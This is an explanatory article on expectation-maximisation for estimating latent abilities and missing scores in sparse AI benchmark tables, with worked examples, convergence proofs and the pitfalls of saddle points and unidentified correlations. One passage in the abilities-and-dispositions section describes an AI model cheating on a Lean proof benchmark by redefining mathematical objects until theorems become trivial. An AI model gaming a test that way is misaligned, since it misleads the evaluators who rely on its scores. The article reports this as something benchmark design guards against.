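# Expectation-maximisation for estimating latent AI capabilities from incomplete evaluation results

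## The score table with gaps and the abilities behind it

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is an algorithm for fitting a statistical model to data with unobserved parts. It alternates between inferring those parts and refitting the model, until neither changes much. Statisticians have used it since the 1970s, and it now has a new use in AI testing. Researchers test AI models on hundreds of benchmarks, but nobody runs every model on every benchmark. No test directly measures the qualities people most want to know about either, such as a model's mathematical ability or its tendency to cheat.

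"Model" has two meanings in this subject. An AI model is a trained program, like those behind chatbots, that turns an input into an output. A statistical model is a set of assumptions, written as equations, about how data arise. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in those equations. Here, "model" on its own means an AI model.

### Benchmarks, items and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a rule for grading them. Meta's AutoformBench has 341 items, each a theorem to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports results for nine models on all 341 items. A model passes an item only if the checker accepts every part of its proof, and its score is the share of items it passes. The strongest of the nine, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 281 items, or 82%. There were 129 items that all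 nine models passed and 59 that none passed.

A score table has one row per AI model and one column per benchmark or, at a finer grain, per item. The item table of Arnal and colleagues has no gaps: nine rows, 341 columns, a pass or a fail in every cell. Tables that combine many benchmarks look more like this invented one, with scores in per cent:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Science questions | Web tasks |
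|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 85 | – |
| B | 70 | 60 | – | 40 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 60 | – |
| D | 60 | – | – | 35 |
| E | – | 70 | 75 | – |

Real tables are emptier. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) gathered published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23.3% of the cells. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These filled about a fifth of the cells, even after the study dropped every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The gaps also follow a pattern. Popular models have scores on popular benchmarks, and laboratories often report scores on different benchmarks for newer models than for older ones.

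### Why not just run the tests?

Running the missing tests is often the right way to fill a single cell, but the cost rises quickly for a whole table, especially with AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools. Testing nine models on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents, cost about $40,000, according to the cost survey *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That covered one run per cell. Eight runs per cell, enough to see how much results vary by chance, would cost roughly $320,000. One pass through PaperBench, where an agent must replicate twenty machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. The typical cost is lower because some agents are cheaper to run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of roughly $800 for testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks. But developers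 pay such sums repeatedly because they test many versions of a model before releasing one.

Another reason, besides money, is that some models have no benchmark in common. In the invented table, this is true of models D and E, so they can only be compared indirectly, through A, B and C, which share benchmarks with both. Buyers choosing between two laboratories' models and researchers tracking progress over several years often face this problem, because old benchmarks become too easy and drop out of use.

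Someone making a safety decision, such as whether to release a model or let it work unattended on a company's computers, has to judge how the model will behave in situations that nobody has tested, either because they are hard to stage or because nobody has thought of them. They have to infer this from the tests that were run, so they need to know which unobserved quantities can be recovered from the filled cells of the score table, and under what assumptions.

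### Missing scores and latent variables

The answer depends heavily on what is unobserved. Model D's coding score is a missing score, which anyone with access to the model could obtain by running the benchmark. That score would be somewhat noisy. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that the same test can give results 1 to 3 points apart from one run to the next, and that changing the testing software can move a score by more than 5 points. Still, we can easily check a method for predicting missing scores by hiding some known scores and comparing its predictions with them.

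A latent variable is a quantity that a statistical model assumes but nobody observes. Mathematical ability is one. Running another mathematics benchmark yields another score, which is evidence about the ability and never a reading of it. What connects the two is an equation. In item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, a simple version gives the chance that a model of ability z passes an item of difficulty b as

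P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − z)).

The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty. It rises towards 1 as ability increases above difficulty and falls towards 0 as ability drops below it.

Abilities on such a scale have no natural unit or zero. Ho and colleagues estimate a single ability for each model, 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high setting. They set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark of common-sense questions, but could have chosen another benchmark. Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Unlike an estimate of a missing score, an estimated ability therefore has no true value to check it against. We can judge it only by its consequences, such as whether it predicts results that weren't used to estimate it.

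### Abilities and dispositions

The latent variables of interest are abilities and dispositions. An ability is what a model can do when it tries, while a disposition is what it tends to do, regardless of ability, such as cheating on tasks. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, using the terms "capability" and "propensity", and supplies test items for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, altruism and the need for power.

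Abilities and dispositions call for different equations. In the formula above, more ability always means a better chance of success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is wrong for many dispositions, because both too little and too much can do harm. Its example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless model takes the 1% chance of $500, and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10. The paper therefore uses a hill-shaped curve, on which success is likely only inside a band. This makes inference harder, because a failure may come from too little of the disposition or too much.

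Confusing abilities with dispositions also leads people to misread ordinary scores. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a system that could assign staff to tasks very well but gets poor results because it favours people of a certain age or gender. A model can also score above its ability by cheating. Arnal and colleagues guard against this by checking each proof in a fresh copy of the original files, because a model that knows Lean well could otherwise redefine the mathematical objects until the theorem becomes trivial. Without this check, their benchmark would have measured a mixture of mathematical skill and willingness to cheat, and nobody could have separated the two afterwards.

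For safety, an AI system's dispositions often matter more than its abilities. A system that can break into computers is much more dangerous if it is also inclined to do so unasked. But public score tables consist mainly of ability tests. In the table Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled, most of the filled cells are for mathematics, coding, tool use and knowledge. A method can therefore do well at filling in such a table without showing anything about dispositions.

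### From scores to likelihoods

Filled cells are informative about empty ones only so far as results go together. Correlation measures how closely two columns of scores rise and fall together. For scores xᵢ and yᵢ of the same models on two benchmarks, with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ),

which lies between −1 and 1. In the invented table, models A, B and C have scores in both mathematics and coding, and the formula gives 0.94. Real scores show similar links: Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, correlates strongly with competition mathematics. They also warn that a pair of benchmarks often has only 5 to 12 models in common, and a correlation from so few points can be far off.

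To get from a correlation to a prediction one needs an assumption about how scores spread. The usual choice is the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve

f(x) = exp( −(x − μ)² / 2σ² ) / ( σ√(2π) ),

in which μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation, a measure of spread. About two thirds of values fall within one standard deviation of the mean. The normal distribution extends to several benchmarks at once, and then the means, the standard deviations and the correlations between pairs settle everything. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) treats each model's scores in this way, after putting all benchmarks on a common scale, and predicts an unseen score by its average value given the seen ones. For model D, whose mathematics score of 60 is ten points below the average of A, B and C, the same recipe gives a coding score of about 59. The assumption is only approximate. Percentages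 cannot pass 0 or 100, and scores bunch up near those limits.

The means, correlations and difficulties in such calculations are parameters, and someone has to estimate them. The standard approach starts from the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under given parameter values. Maximum likelihood picks the values that make this probability as large as possible:

θ̂ = the θ at which L(θ) = P(observed data | θ) is largest.

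Suppose three models have known abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and the weakest fails an item that the other two pass. The item's difficulty, b, is the unknown parameter. Under the item response formula, the probability of this pattern is 0.27 if b is 0 and 0.23 if b is −2. The probability peaks at 0.33 near b = −0.8, so that value of b is the maximum likelihood estimate.

### When part of the data is hidden

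The catch in that example is the word "known". Nobody observes the abilities, so the probability of the results has to take in every value the abilities might have had, each weighted by how probable it is. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that a model's ability is either −1 or 1 with equal chances, and that two items both have difficulty 0. At the low ability a model passes each item with probability 0.27, and at the high ability with probability 0.73. The probability that a model of unknown ability passes both is

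½ × 0.27² + ½ × 0.73² ≈ 0.30.

Two independent tosses of a fair coin would both come up heads with probability 0.25. The probability of passing both items is higher because a pass on one is evidence of high ability, which makes a pass on the other more likely. Hidden ability thus produces correlation between visible results, which an estimator can use to infer that ability.

If ability can take any value on a continuous scale, the sum becomes an integral. Write yᵢ for all the observed results of model i, b for the difficulties of all the items, and f(z) for the distribution of ability, usually a normal one. The likelihood of the whole table is the product, over all models, of

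∫ P(yᵢ | z, b) f(z) dz.

Missing scores enter in the same manner, with z standing for the contents of the empty cells. (The calculation then assumes that the emptiness of a cell is no clue to what it would have contained, which fails if laboratories hold back their poor results.)

This expression is awkward to maximise because the abilities are unknown. The usual first step is to take logarithms, which turn products into sums. If the abilities were known, the logarithm of the likelihood would split into one term per item, each containing only that item's difficulty, so one could fit the items separately, much as in the example with three models. With unknown abilities, each model contributes the logarithm of an integral. A logarithm can't be moved inside an integral or a sum, so the items can no longer be fitted separately. The best value for one item's difficulty depends on how able the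 models that passed it are, and the evidence for that lies in their results on all the other items, whose difficulties are also unknown.

The integral can also require a lot of computation. A computer can approximate it by trying, say, 20 values of a single ability, but with five separate abilities, trying 20 values of each means 3.2 million points for every model. If the scores follow a normal distribution, gaps don't require numerical integration, because the scores in the remaining columns are also normally distributed. But each row has its own pattern of gaps, so in general there is no formula for computing the best means and correlations in one step.

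General-purpose optimisers can still maximise such a likelihood numerically, and many researchers use them. EM instead exploits the fact that the difficulties are easy to fit given values for the abilities, and the abilities are easy to infer given values for the difficulties.

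## How expectation-maximisation works

Statisticians invented this alternation several times before it had a name. Geneticists used it in the 1950s to estimate how common a gene is. H. O. Hartley published a version for counts in 1958, Leonard Baum and colleagues published one in 1970 for sequences driven by hidden states, and Orchard and Woodbury published one in 1972 for normally distributed data with gaps. Filling such gaps with linear predictions goes back at least to 1957, according to *Likelihood Estimation with Incomplete Array Variate Observations* (2012). In *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm* (1977), Dempster, Laird and Rubin showed that these procedures were all one algorithm, named it EM and proved its main property in general. In the discussion printed with the paper, Baum objected that his 1970 theorem already contained the central proof. Dempster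 and colleagues replied that he had not recognised in his article how widely the result applied.

"Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm" opens with an example from genetics. Of 197 animals, 125, 18, 20 and 34 fall into four categories, which in theory have probabilities ½ + π/4, (1 − π)/4, (1 − π)/4 and π/4, with π unknown. The first category mixes two kinds of animal that look the same, one with probability ½ and the other with probability π/4. If we knew the number x of the second kind, the best estimate of π would be the proportion (x + 34) / (x + 34 + 18 + 20). Given π, the expected value of x is 125 × (π/4) / (½ + π/4). Starting from π = 0.5, the second formula gives x = 25, and the first then gives π = 59/97 ≈ 0.608. Repeating both steps gives 0.624, and after a few more rounds the estimate settles at 0.627, the maximum likelihood value.

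### The E-step and the M-step

In general, write y for all the observed results, z for everything unobserved (abilities, missing scores or both) and θ for the parameters. If we knew z, we would choose the θ that maximises log P(y, z | θ), the complete-data log-likelihood. Since we don't, EM maximises its average over the values that z might have, each weighted by its probability given the observed data and the current parameters θₜ:

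Q(θ | θₜ) = ∫ log P(y, z | θ) · P(z | y, θₜ) dz.

In Q, the current parameter values θₜ are fixed and only determine the weights, while θ varies. The E-step (for "expectation") computes the weights and the averages needed for Q. The M-step (for "maximisation") sets θₜ₊₁ to the θ that maximises Q. The two steps then repeat with θₜ₊₁ in place of θₜ.

The logarithm is now inside the integral, unlike in the original likelihood, so in an item response model the M-step can fit each item's difficulty separately.

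Each round of EM uses the current parameter values to infer the hidden data, then uses the inferred data to produce new parameter values. The maximum likelihood estimate is a set of values that a round leaves unchanged. Beale, one of the discussants in 1976, said that he and his student Little had been puzzled by the apparent circularity of inferring the parameters and the hidden data from each other, but had concluded that the procedure was not circular.

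How practical this is depends on the statistical model. In the genetic example, the E-step has to compute one number, x. For other models it may have to compute a function of θ, which a computer can evaluate only at selected points. Dempster and colleagues conceded that strictly separating the two steps works well only when the M-step is easy to compute from a limited set of expected values.

### Why no round lowers the likelihood

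EM maximises Q, but the aim is to maximise the likelihood of the observed data. The two are linked by Jensen's inequality, which implies that the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. For example, the average of 1 and 100 is 50.5, and its base-10 logarithm is about 1.70. The logarithms of 1 and 100 are 0 and 2, and their average is 1. The two sides are equal only if all the numbers averaged are the same.

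Write ℓ(θ) = log P(y | θ) for the log-likelihood and w(z) = P(z | y, θₜ) for the weights from the E-step. Multiplying and dividing by w(z) inside the integral changes nothing, and Jensen's inequality then gives

ℓ(θ) = log ∫ w(z) · [P(y, z | θ) / w(z)] dz ≥ ∫ w(z) · log [P(y, z | θ) / w(z)] dz.

Call the right-hand side B(θ | θₜ). It equals Q(θ | θₜ) minus ∫ w(z) log w(z) dz, and that integral does not contain θ. The M-step, by maximising Q, therefore maximises B as well. At θ = θₜ, the ratio in square brackets is P(y, z | θₜ) / P(z | y, θₜ), which is P(y | θₜ) whatever the value of z. All the numbers in the average are then the same, so B(θₜ | θₜ) = ℓ(θₜ). In other words, B lies on or below the log-likelihood everywhere and touches it at the current parameters. Tian, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *The normalized expectation-maximization (N-EM) algorithm*, set out the proof in this form, which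 ends in a short chain:

ℓ(θₜ₊₁) ≥ B(θₜ₊₁ | θₜ) ≥ B(θₜ | θₜ) = ℓ(θₜ).

The first relation holds because B is a lower bound, and the second because θₜ₊₁ maximises B. So the likelihood never falls from one round to the next. If it falls by more than rounding error when a program runs, the code is wrong. *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) points out that the proof does not ensure that EM reaches the true parameters. EM can also stop at a local maximum or a saddle point.

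### Normal scores with missing cells

Suppose, as before, that each model's scores follow a normal distribution, now with mean vector μ and covariance matrix S. The diagonal entries of S are the benchmarks' variances (their standard deviations squared). Each other entry is the covariance of two benchmarks (their correlation times both standard deviations). If the table were complete, we could compute the best μ and S from the sum of each column, the sum of its squares, and the sum of the products of each pair of columns. The E-step only has to compute the expected values of these sums.

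For each model, split the benchmarks into the observed ones, o, and the missing ones, m. Then Sₘₒ is the block of S that holds the covariances between missing and observed benchmarks, and the other blocks follow the same pattern. Given the observed scores xₒ, the missing scores have the conditional mean and conditional covariance

x̂ₘ = μₘ + Sₘₒ Sₒₒ⁻¹ (xₒ − μₒ),

C = Sₘₘ − Sₘₒ Sₒₒ⁻¹ Sₒₘ.

The first formula is an ordinary regression prediction of the missing scores from the observed ones. The second gives the variation that remains around that prediction. Now let x̃ᵢ be the row of model i with x̂ₘ in its gaps, and let Cᵢ be its conditional covariance, with zeros for the benchmarks that have scores. The M-step for n models is

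μ ← (1/n) Σᵢ x̃ᵢ,

S ← (1/n) Σᵢ [ (x̃ᵢ − μ)(x̃ᵢ − μ)ᵀ + Cᵢ ].

Apart from Cᵢ, these are the ordinary mean and covariance of the filled-in table. Cᵢ is needed because the expected square of an unknown number is the square of its expected value plus its variance, so squaring a best guess gives an underestimate. For this reason, Dempster and colleagues warned against simply filling in the missing cells of normally distributed data. *Robust low-rank covariance matrix estimation with a general pattern of missing values* (2021) describes EM as filling in functions of the missing values rather than the values themselves. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* applies exactly these updates to benchmark scores, stopping when a round changes the covariance matrix by less than 0.05%.

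### Five models and one missing score

Suppose five models score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on benchmark A. The first four score 20, 30, 50 and 60 on benchmark B, and the fifth has no B score. A simple starting value for the missing score is 40, the average of the four known B scores.

With 40 in the gap, the average is 30 on A and 40 on B, and the regression line through the five points has a slope of 0.7. At A = 50, which is 20 points above average, the line predicts 40 + 0.7 × 20 = 54. With 54 in the gap, the average on B rises to 42.8 and the slope to 0.98, so the next prediction is 42.8 + 0.98 × 20 = 62.4. Every round follows the same rule:

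new = 30 + 0.6 × old.

The factor 0.6 has two parts. Raising the filled-in score by one point raises the average on B by 0.2 and the slope by 0.02. At 20 points above the average of A, the steeper slope adds another 0.4. The filled-in score stops changing when it equals 30 plus 0.6 times itself, which happens at 75. The regression line through the four complete pairs, B = 5 + 1.4 × A, also gives 75 at A = 50. The two values should match, because a filled-in score carries no information and should not move the line.

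The table shows the first six rounds, starting with no allowance for uncertainty about the filled-in score. The residual variance is the variance of the B scores around the line. The log-likelihood is for the four known B scores, given the A scores.

| Round | Filled-in B score | Residual variance | Log-likelihood | Residual variance without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 102 | −14.5 | 102 |
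| 2 | 54 | 59.7 | −12.9 | 39.3 |
| 3 | 62.4 | 28.6 | −11.4 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 67.4 | 14.3 | −10.2 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 70.5 | 8.5 | −9.4 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 72.3 | 6.3 | −9.1 | 4.6 |
| Limit | 75 | 5 | −8.9 | 4 |

The residual variances in the last column are too low because they are calculated without the conditional variance C in the M-step. The four complete pairs have residuals of 1, −3, 3 and −1 from their fitted line. Their squares sum to 20, so the residual variance is 20/4 = 5. In the filled-in table, the fifth point lies exactly on the line, so it adds nothing to the sum of squares but still counts in the average, which gives 20/5 = 4. With C included, the residual variance v must satisfy v = (20 + v)/5, so v = 5.

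Roche (2011), in *EM algorithm and variants*, calls the shortcut of plugging in the single most probable value classification EM. It is often quicker and easier to program, but it doesn't maximise the likelihood of the observed data or guarantee that the likelihood never falls. The variance error grows with the number of missing scores. If 80 of 100 models had no B score, leaving out C would give a fifth of the correct variance. In a table with gaps in many columns, the next round's predictions also use the variances that are too small, which introduces errors into the filled-in scores.

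The example is easy to check because only one column has a gap. Hippert-Ferrer, Sportisse and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Data in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, note that direct formulas exist for such staircase-like patterns, in which a model without a score in one column has none in any later column either. For most other patterns one has to iterate. Even here, though, the fifth model's score on A is useful. EM estimates the average on B at 5 + 1.4 × 30 = 47, whereas the four known scores average 40, because the model with the gap is the strongest of the five. (This assumes that the gap itself is no clue to the missing score.)

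Even the correct maximum likelihood value of 5 is probably too low, because the line was fitted to the same four points. The standard correction for complete data divides the sum of squares by the number of points minus the number of fitted coefficients, here 4 − 2, which gives 10. Dempster and colleagues knew of no standard correction for cases where much of the data used for prediction is missing. Sparse score tables often lack much of this data.

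### Why EM slows down as more information is missing

In the example, the filled-in score starts 35 points from its limit, and the distance then shrinks to 21, 12.6 and 7.6. Each round leaves 60% of the error, because the previous guess is one of the five points that determine the new line, and pulls the line towards itself. Dempster and colleagues showed that EM generally behaves like this near its limit, and they identified the factor:

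next error ≈ (missing information / complete-data information) × current error.

Information here means the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. The sharper the curve, the more precisely the data determine the parameter. With several parameters, the ratio becomes a matrix, and its largest eigenvalue determines the long-run rate of convergence. Some parameters may converge in a few rounds while others take hundreds.

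The share of missing information can differ greatly from the share of empty cells. In the example, only one cell in ten is empty, but the factor is 0.6 because the missing score is at the end of the range, where a single score strongly influences the line. If the model that scored 30 on A were missing its B score instead, the factor would be 0.2.

At a factor of 0.6, EM takes 12 rounds to bring the filled-in score within 0.1 of its limit. At 0.98 it would take about 290. Rolf Sundberg, another of the 1976 discussants, reported factors above 0.98 in his work on mixtures of distributions and judged EM impractical for them. Slow convergence is also easy to mistake for convergence, because most programs stop when the estimates hardly change. For a factor λ, the remaining distance to the limit is λ/(1 − λ) times the latest step, which is 1.5 times the step at 0.6 and 49 times at 0.98.

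One remedy is to extrapolate, using a method called Aitken's acceleration. If each round leaves 60% of the error, the first step, from 40 to 54, covers 40% of the distance to the limit, so the limit is 40 + 14/0.4 = 75. With many parameters, the 60% factor becomes a matrix that one has to estimate, and Roche warns that the accelerated algorithm can lower the likelihood.

Another option is to switch to the Newton-Raphson method, which uses second derivatives and is much faster close to a maximum. But it can move towards a minimum from a poor starting point, and the matrix of second derivatives can be huge. A normal distribution over the 133 benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected has 9,044 means, variances and covariances, so the matrix would have about 82 million entries. Little described EM in 1976 as safe because it is "stupid".

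EM's speed also depends on what the analyst treats as missing. Little gave the example of an analysis with nine groups of 31 to 87 observations, which would be simple if the group sizes followed a regular pattern. Bringing every group up to 87 takes 266 invented observations. He found another regular pattern that needs only about 30, so much less information is missing and EM converges faster.

### Generalised, stochastic and variational EM

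The proof that the likelihood never falls requires only that each M-step increase Q, not maximise it. Algorithms that only increase Q are called generalised EM, and they help when Q is hard to maximise. The algorithm in *Sequential Monte Carlo EM for multivariate probit models* (2011), for example, updates a covariance matrix with the regression coefficients held fixed, then updates the coefficients using the new matrix. When the integral in the E-step is hard to compute, random draws can replace it. Stochastic EM fills in the hidden data with one random draw from their conditional distribution, and Monte Carlo EM averages over many. With either method, the estimates fluctuate and the likelihood can fall in some rounds. Hippert-Ferrer and colleagues describe a related method for gaps in share prices, whose heavy-tailed distribution leads to an integral with no closed form.

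Radford Neal and Geoffrey Hinton found a way to see both steps as maximisations. For any distribution q of the hidden data, define

F(θ, q) = ∫ q(z) · log [P(y, z | θ) / q(z)] dz.

This is the lower bound from the proof, with q in place of the weights w. It equals ℓ(θ) minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and P(z | y, θ), which measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero only when they agree. The E-step therefore maximises F over q with θ fixed, by setting q to P(z | y, θ), and the M-step maximises F over θ with q fixed. This variational reading of EM also justifies incomplete E-steps, because any change to q that raises F is progress. For instance, a program could update the inferred abilities of a few models at a time. *An efficient EM algorithm for both element-wise and structural missingness* (2026) does something similar for normal data with many gaps. It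 updates the conditional covariance one missing cell at a time, and repeated sweeps lead to the exact result.

### Standard errors

EM produces estimates but no standard errors, which measure how far an estimate is likely to be off. The Newton-Raphson method gives standard errors as a by-product because it already computes the second derivatives of the log-likelihood. Getting them from EM takes extra work, and people are tempted to analyse the filled-in table as if it were complete. T. J. Orchard complained in 1976 of meeting people who did this with 30% of their data missing.

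The extra work rests on an identity that Roche derives:

observed information = complete-data information − missing information.

The inverse of the observed information is an estimate of the covariance matrix of the parameters, and the square roots of its diagonal entries are the standard errors. With a single parameter, the calculation needs only the convergence factor λ, which one can read off the successive rounds. As Cedric Smith pointed out in the 1976 discussion and Dempster and colleagues confirmed, the variance of the estimate is

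variance with complete data / (1 − λ).

In the five-model example, if all five B scores were real, the estimated height of the regression line at A = 50 would have a variance of 0.6 times the residual variance. Dividing by 1 − 0.6 gives 1.5 times the residual variance, which matches the textbook formula for a line fitted to the four complete pairs. With a residual variance of 5, the variance of the estimate is 7.5 and its standard error is 2.7. Treating the filled-in table as complete would give a standard error of 1.7.

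A prediction of the fifth model's B score is even less certain, because real scores scatter around the line. Adding the residual variance of 5 to the 7.5 gives a total variance of 12.5, or a standard deviation of 3.5. The E-step gives a standard deviation of only √5, or 2.2, because it treats the current parameters as if they were known exactly. Error bars for missing scores taken directly from the last E-step are therefore too narrow, especially when few models have both scores.

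There are several ways to estimate standard errors when the model has many parameters. One is to compute the second derivatives of the log-likelihood once, after EM has finished. Another is to estimate these derivatives from the differences between successive rounds, as Hartley did in 1958. A third is the bootstrap, which draws rows from the table at random with replacement, runs EM again on the new table, and repeats this several hundred times to see how much the estimates vary. The bootstrap needs no derivatives, but it multiplies the computing time and works poorly with few rows. Standard errors based on second derivatives describe the shape of the likelihood only around the point where EM stopped, so they can be small even when a better solution lies elsewhere.

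## Local maxima, saddle points and flat directions

EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can converge to a local maximum that is lower than another, to a saddle point, which is not a maximum at all, or to a point on a flat ridge, along which very different estimates fit the data equally well. In each case the estimates stop changing and the program reports that it has converged.

### What ascent guarantees

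Dempster and colleagues also offered a proof that the parameters converge to a maximum, but their conditions were not sufficient. Wu gave correct conditions in *On the Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm* (1983). He proved that, for a wide class of statistical models with bounded parameters, EM can only approach stationary points, where the likelihood has zero slope in every direction.

EM can stop at parameters that don't maximise the likelihood. The lower bound B from the ascent proof touches the log-likelihood at the current parameters, and the two have the same slope there. If the M-step leaves the parameters unchanged, B has zero slope at that point, so the log-likelihood does too. But the slope is also zero at lower peaks, at saddle points and along flat ridges. Wu's theorem guarantees that EM reaches the maximum from any start only if the likelihood has a single peak and no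 other stationary point.

The condition about bounds also matters in practice. On 188 AutoformBench items, either all nine models passed or all nine failed. In an item response model, the probability of nine passes keeps rising as the item's difficulty falls towards minus infinity, and the probability of nine failures keeps rising as the difficulty grows, so no finite difficulty fits these items best. EM would keep moving their difficulties outwards until the stopping rule ended the run, and the difficulties it reported would depend on that rule.

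### Murray's example

In the published discussion of the paper by Dempster and colleagues, Gordon Murray gave a small example of EM going wrong. His data can be read as the scores of twelve models on two benchmarks, A and B, with each score measured as the difference from a known average. Four models ran both benchmarks and scored (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Four ran only A, scoring 2, 2, −2 and −2, and four ran only B, with the same scores. EM is used to estimate the variance of each benchmark and the correlation between them, assuming a normal distribution.

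The four complete pairs favour neither sign of the correlation, since their products, 1, −1, −1 and 1, add up to zero. One might therefore expect an estimate of zero. With a common variance v and a correlation ρ, the log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

ℓ = −8 log v − 2 log(1 − ρ²) − 4 / (v(1 − ρ²)) − 16/v.

Setting both derivatives to zero gives three solutions:

| Point | Correlation | Variance | Log-likelihood | Predicted B score of a model with 2 on A |
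|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | +1/2 | 8/3 | −29.97 | +1 |
| Saddle point | 0 | 5/2 | −30.03 | 0 |
| Maximum | −1/2 | 8/3 | −29.97 | −1 |

The likelihood is lower at a correlation of zero than at nearby values. The models with only one score raise the variances to about 2.5, and with variances that large, the four complete pairs lie unusually close to the centre. A normal distribution with a positive or negative correlation has a higher peak at its centre than an uncorrelated one with the same variances, so it makes these four pairs more probable.

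If EM starts with a correlation of zero, it stays there. The E-step predicts a score of 0 in every gap, so the filled-in rows add nothing to the sum of products. The products from the complete rows also sum to zero, so the M-step returns a correlation of zero. Starting from the simplest available statistics would put EM at exactly this point, because the eight known scores on each benchmark have a variance of 20/8 = 2.5 and the complete pairs have a correlation of 0.

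A start slightly to one side of the saddle point escapes, but slowly. With a small correlation ρ, the filled-in rows contribute 32ρ to the sum of products. Dividing by 12 models and by the variance of 2.5 gives a new correlation of 1.07ρ, so getting from 0.01 to 0.1 takes about 36 rounds. A tiny random offset is not enough, because the 0.05% stopping rule in *Submodular Benchmark Selection* would end the run at once at any correlation below about 0.0075. A start at 0.1 or −0.1 leads to the maximum on its own side.

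The likelihood is only 6% higher at the maxima than at the saddle point. It would have to be nearly seven times as high as at the saddle point for the usual 5% test to detect a correlation. The twelve models' results therefore give almost no evidence about whether the benchmarks are correlated, yet EM still returns a single estimate of the correlation, which is 0, 1/2 or −1/2 depending on where it started.

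### How often this happens

Murray conceded that the tie between the two maxima was artificial and that one maximum is normally the highest. But he had built the example because of a real problem with an eight-variable data set, where he had obtained two solutions that agreed on nearly everything except one variance, which differed by a factor of 30. He also ran EM on many simulated data sets from two starting points, one with uncorrelated variables and one estimated from the complete rows alone. It was not unusual for the two runs to end at different maxima in about 5% of cases. He pointed out that two starts can give only a lower bound on how common the problem is. In the twelve-model example, both starting points have a correlation of zero, so both runs would be stuck at the saddle point and would agree with each other.

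For two normally distributed variables, one can find every stationary point by algebra. Hoşten and Sullivant (2007), in *The Algebraic Complexity of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Bivariate Missing Data*, showed that the equations have nine solutions, most of which are usually complex numbers and therefore irrelevant. In one of their simulations, some values were missing by chance and others because the first variable, which remained visible, was below −1. Of the 1,000 data sets, 985 had a single real solution, which was the maximum. In another simulation, the two variables had a strong negative correlation and each value was missing whenever it was itself below −1. Of those 1,000 data sets, 765 had two local maxima.

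Hoşten and Sullivant suggest that if EM finds several maxima, the assumption that scores are missing at random deserves a closer look. The twelve-model table fits the pattern, since every model tested on both benchmarks scored close to average and every model tested on only one scored far from it. This warning sign is not reliable in either direction, though. Nearly a quarter of the data sets with selectively hidden values did not show the pattern, and strong negative correlations are rare among benchmarks.

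### Benchmarks that no model ran together

If we remove the four models tested on both benchmarks, eight remain, four with a score on A and four with a score on B. Their likelihood depends on the two variances, whose best value is 4, but not on the correlation. Every correlation between −1 and 1 fits equally well, so the likelihood has an exactly level ridge and the correlation is not identified.

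EM still returns an answer. If it starts with variances of 4 and a correlation of 0.7, it fills the gaps with scores that follow a correlation of 0.7, computes the correlation of the completed table and gets 0.7 back. If it starts at −0.3, it returns −0.3. If it starts with a correlation of 0.7 but variances of 1, the correlation changes for a few rounds and settles at 0.89, which the data support no better than 0.7 or −0.3.

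The convergence factor from the previous section differs between maxima, saddle points and ridges. Near either of Murray's maxima it is 0.88, so each round leaves 88% of the error. At his saddle point it is 1.07, so small departures grow. On the level ridge it is exactly 1, because all the information about the correlation is missing, and an error never shrinks. After a run, one can check which kind of point it reached by computing the second derivatives of the log-likelihood. The log-likelihood curves downwards in every direction at a peak, curves upwards in at least one direction at a typical saddle point, and does not curve along a ridge.

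In larger tables the ridge usually has ends. Suppose that no model ran both A and B, but many ran A together with a third benchmark, C, and many others ran B together with C. The correlation between A and B must then lie in the range

r_AC · r_BC ± √( (1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²) ).

If A and B each have a correlation of 0.8 with C, the correlation between A and B can be anywhere from 0.28 to 1. A statistical model with a single ability gives 0.64, the middle of the range, because it assumes that A and B have nothing in common beyond what C also measures. That assumption may be sensible, but it cannot be tested with these data.

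Such pairs are likely in real tables. If the filled cells in the table of Zeng and Papailiopoulos were scattered evenly at random, two benchmarks would share four or five models on average, and about 80 of the 8,778 pairs would share none. An uneven pattern can leave many more. The risk is greatest when a new set of tests replaces an old one. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) combine two successive versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, each with six benchmarks. Of their 285 models, 168 come from the old version and 215 from the new one, so 98 appear in both. Only those 98 models provide direct evidence about the 36 correlations between an old benchmark and a new one.

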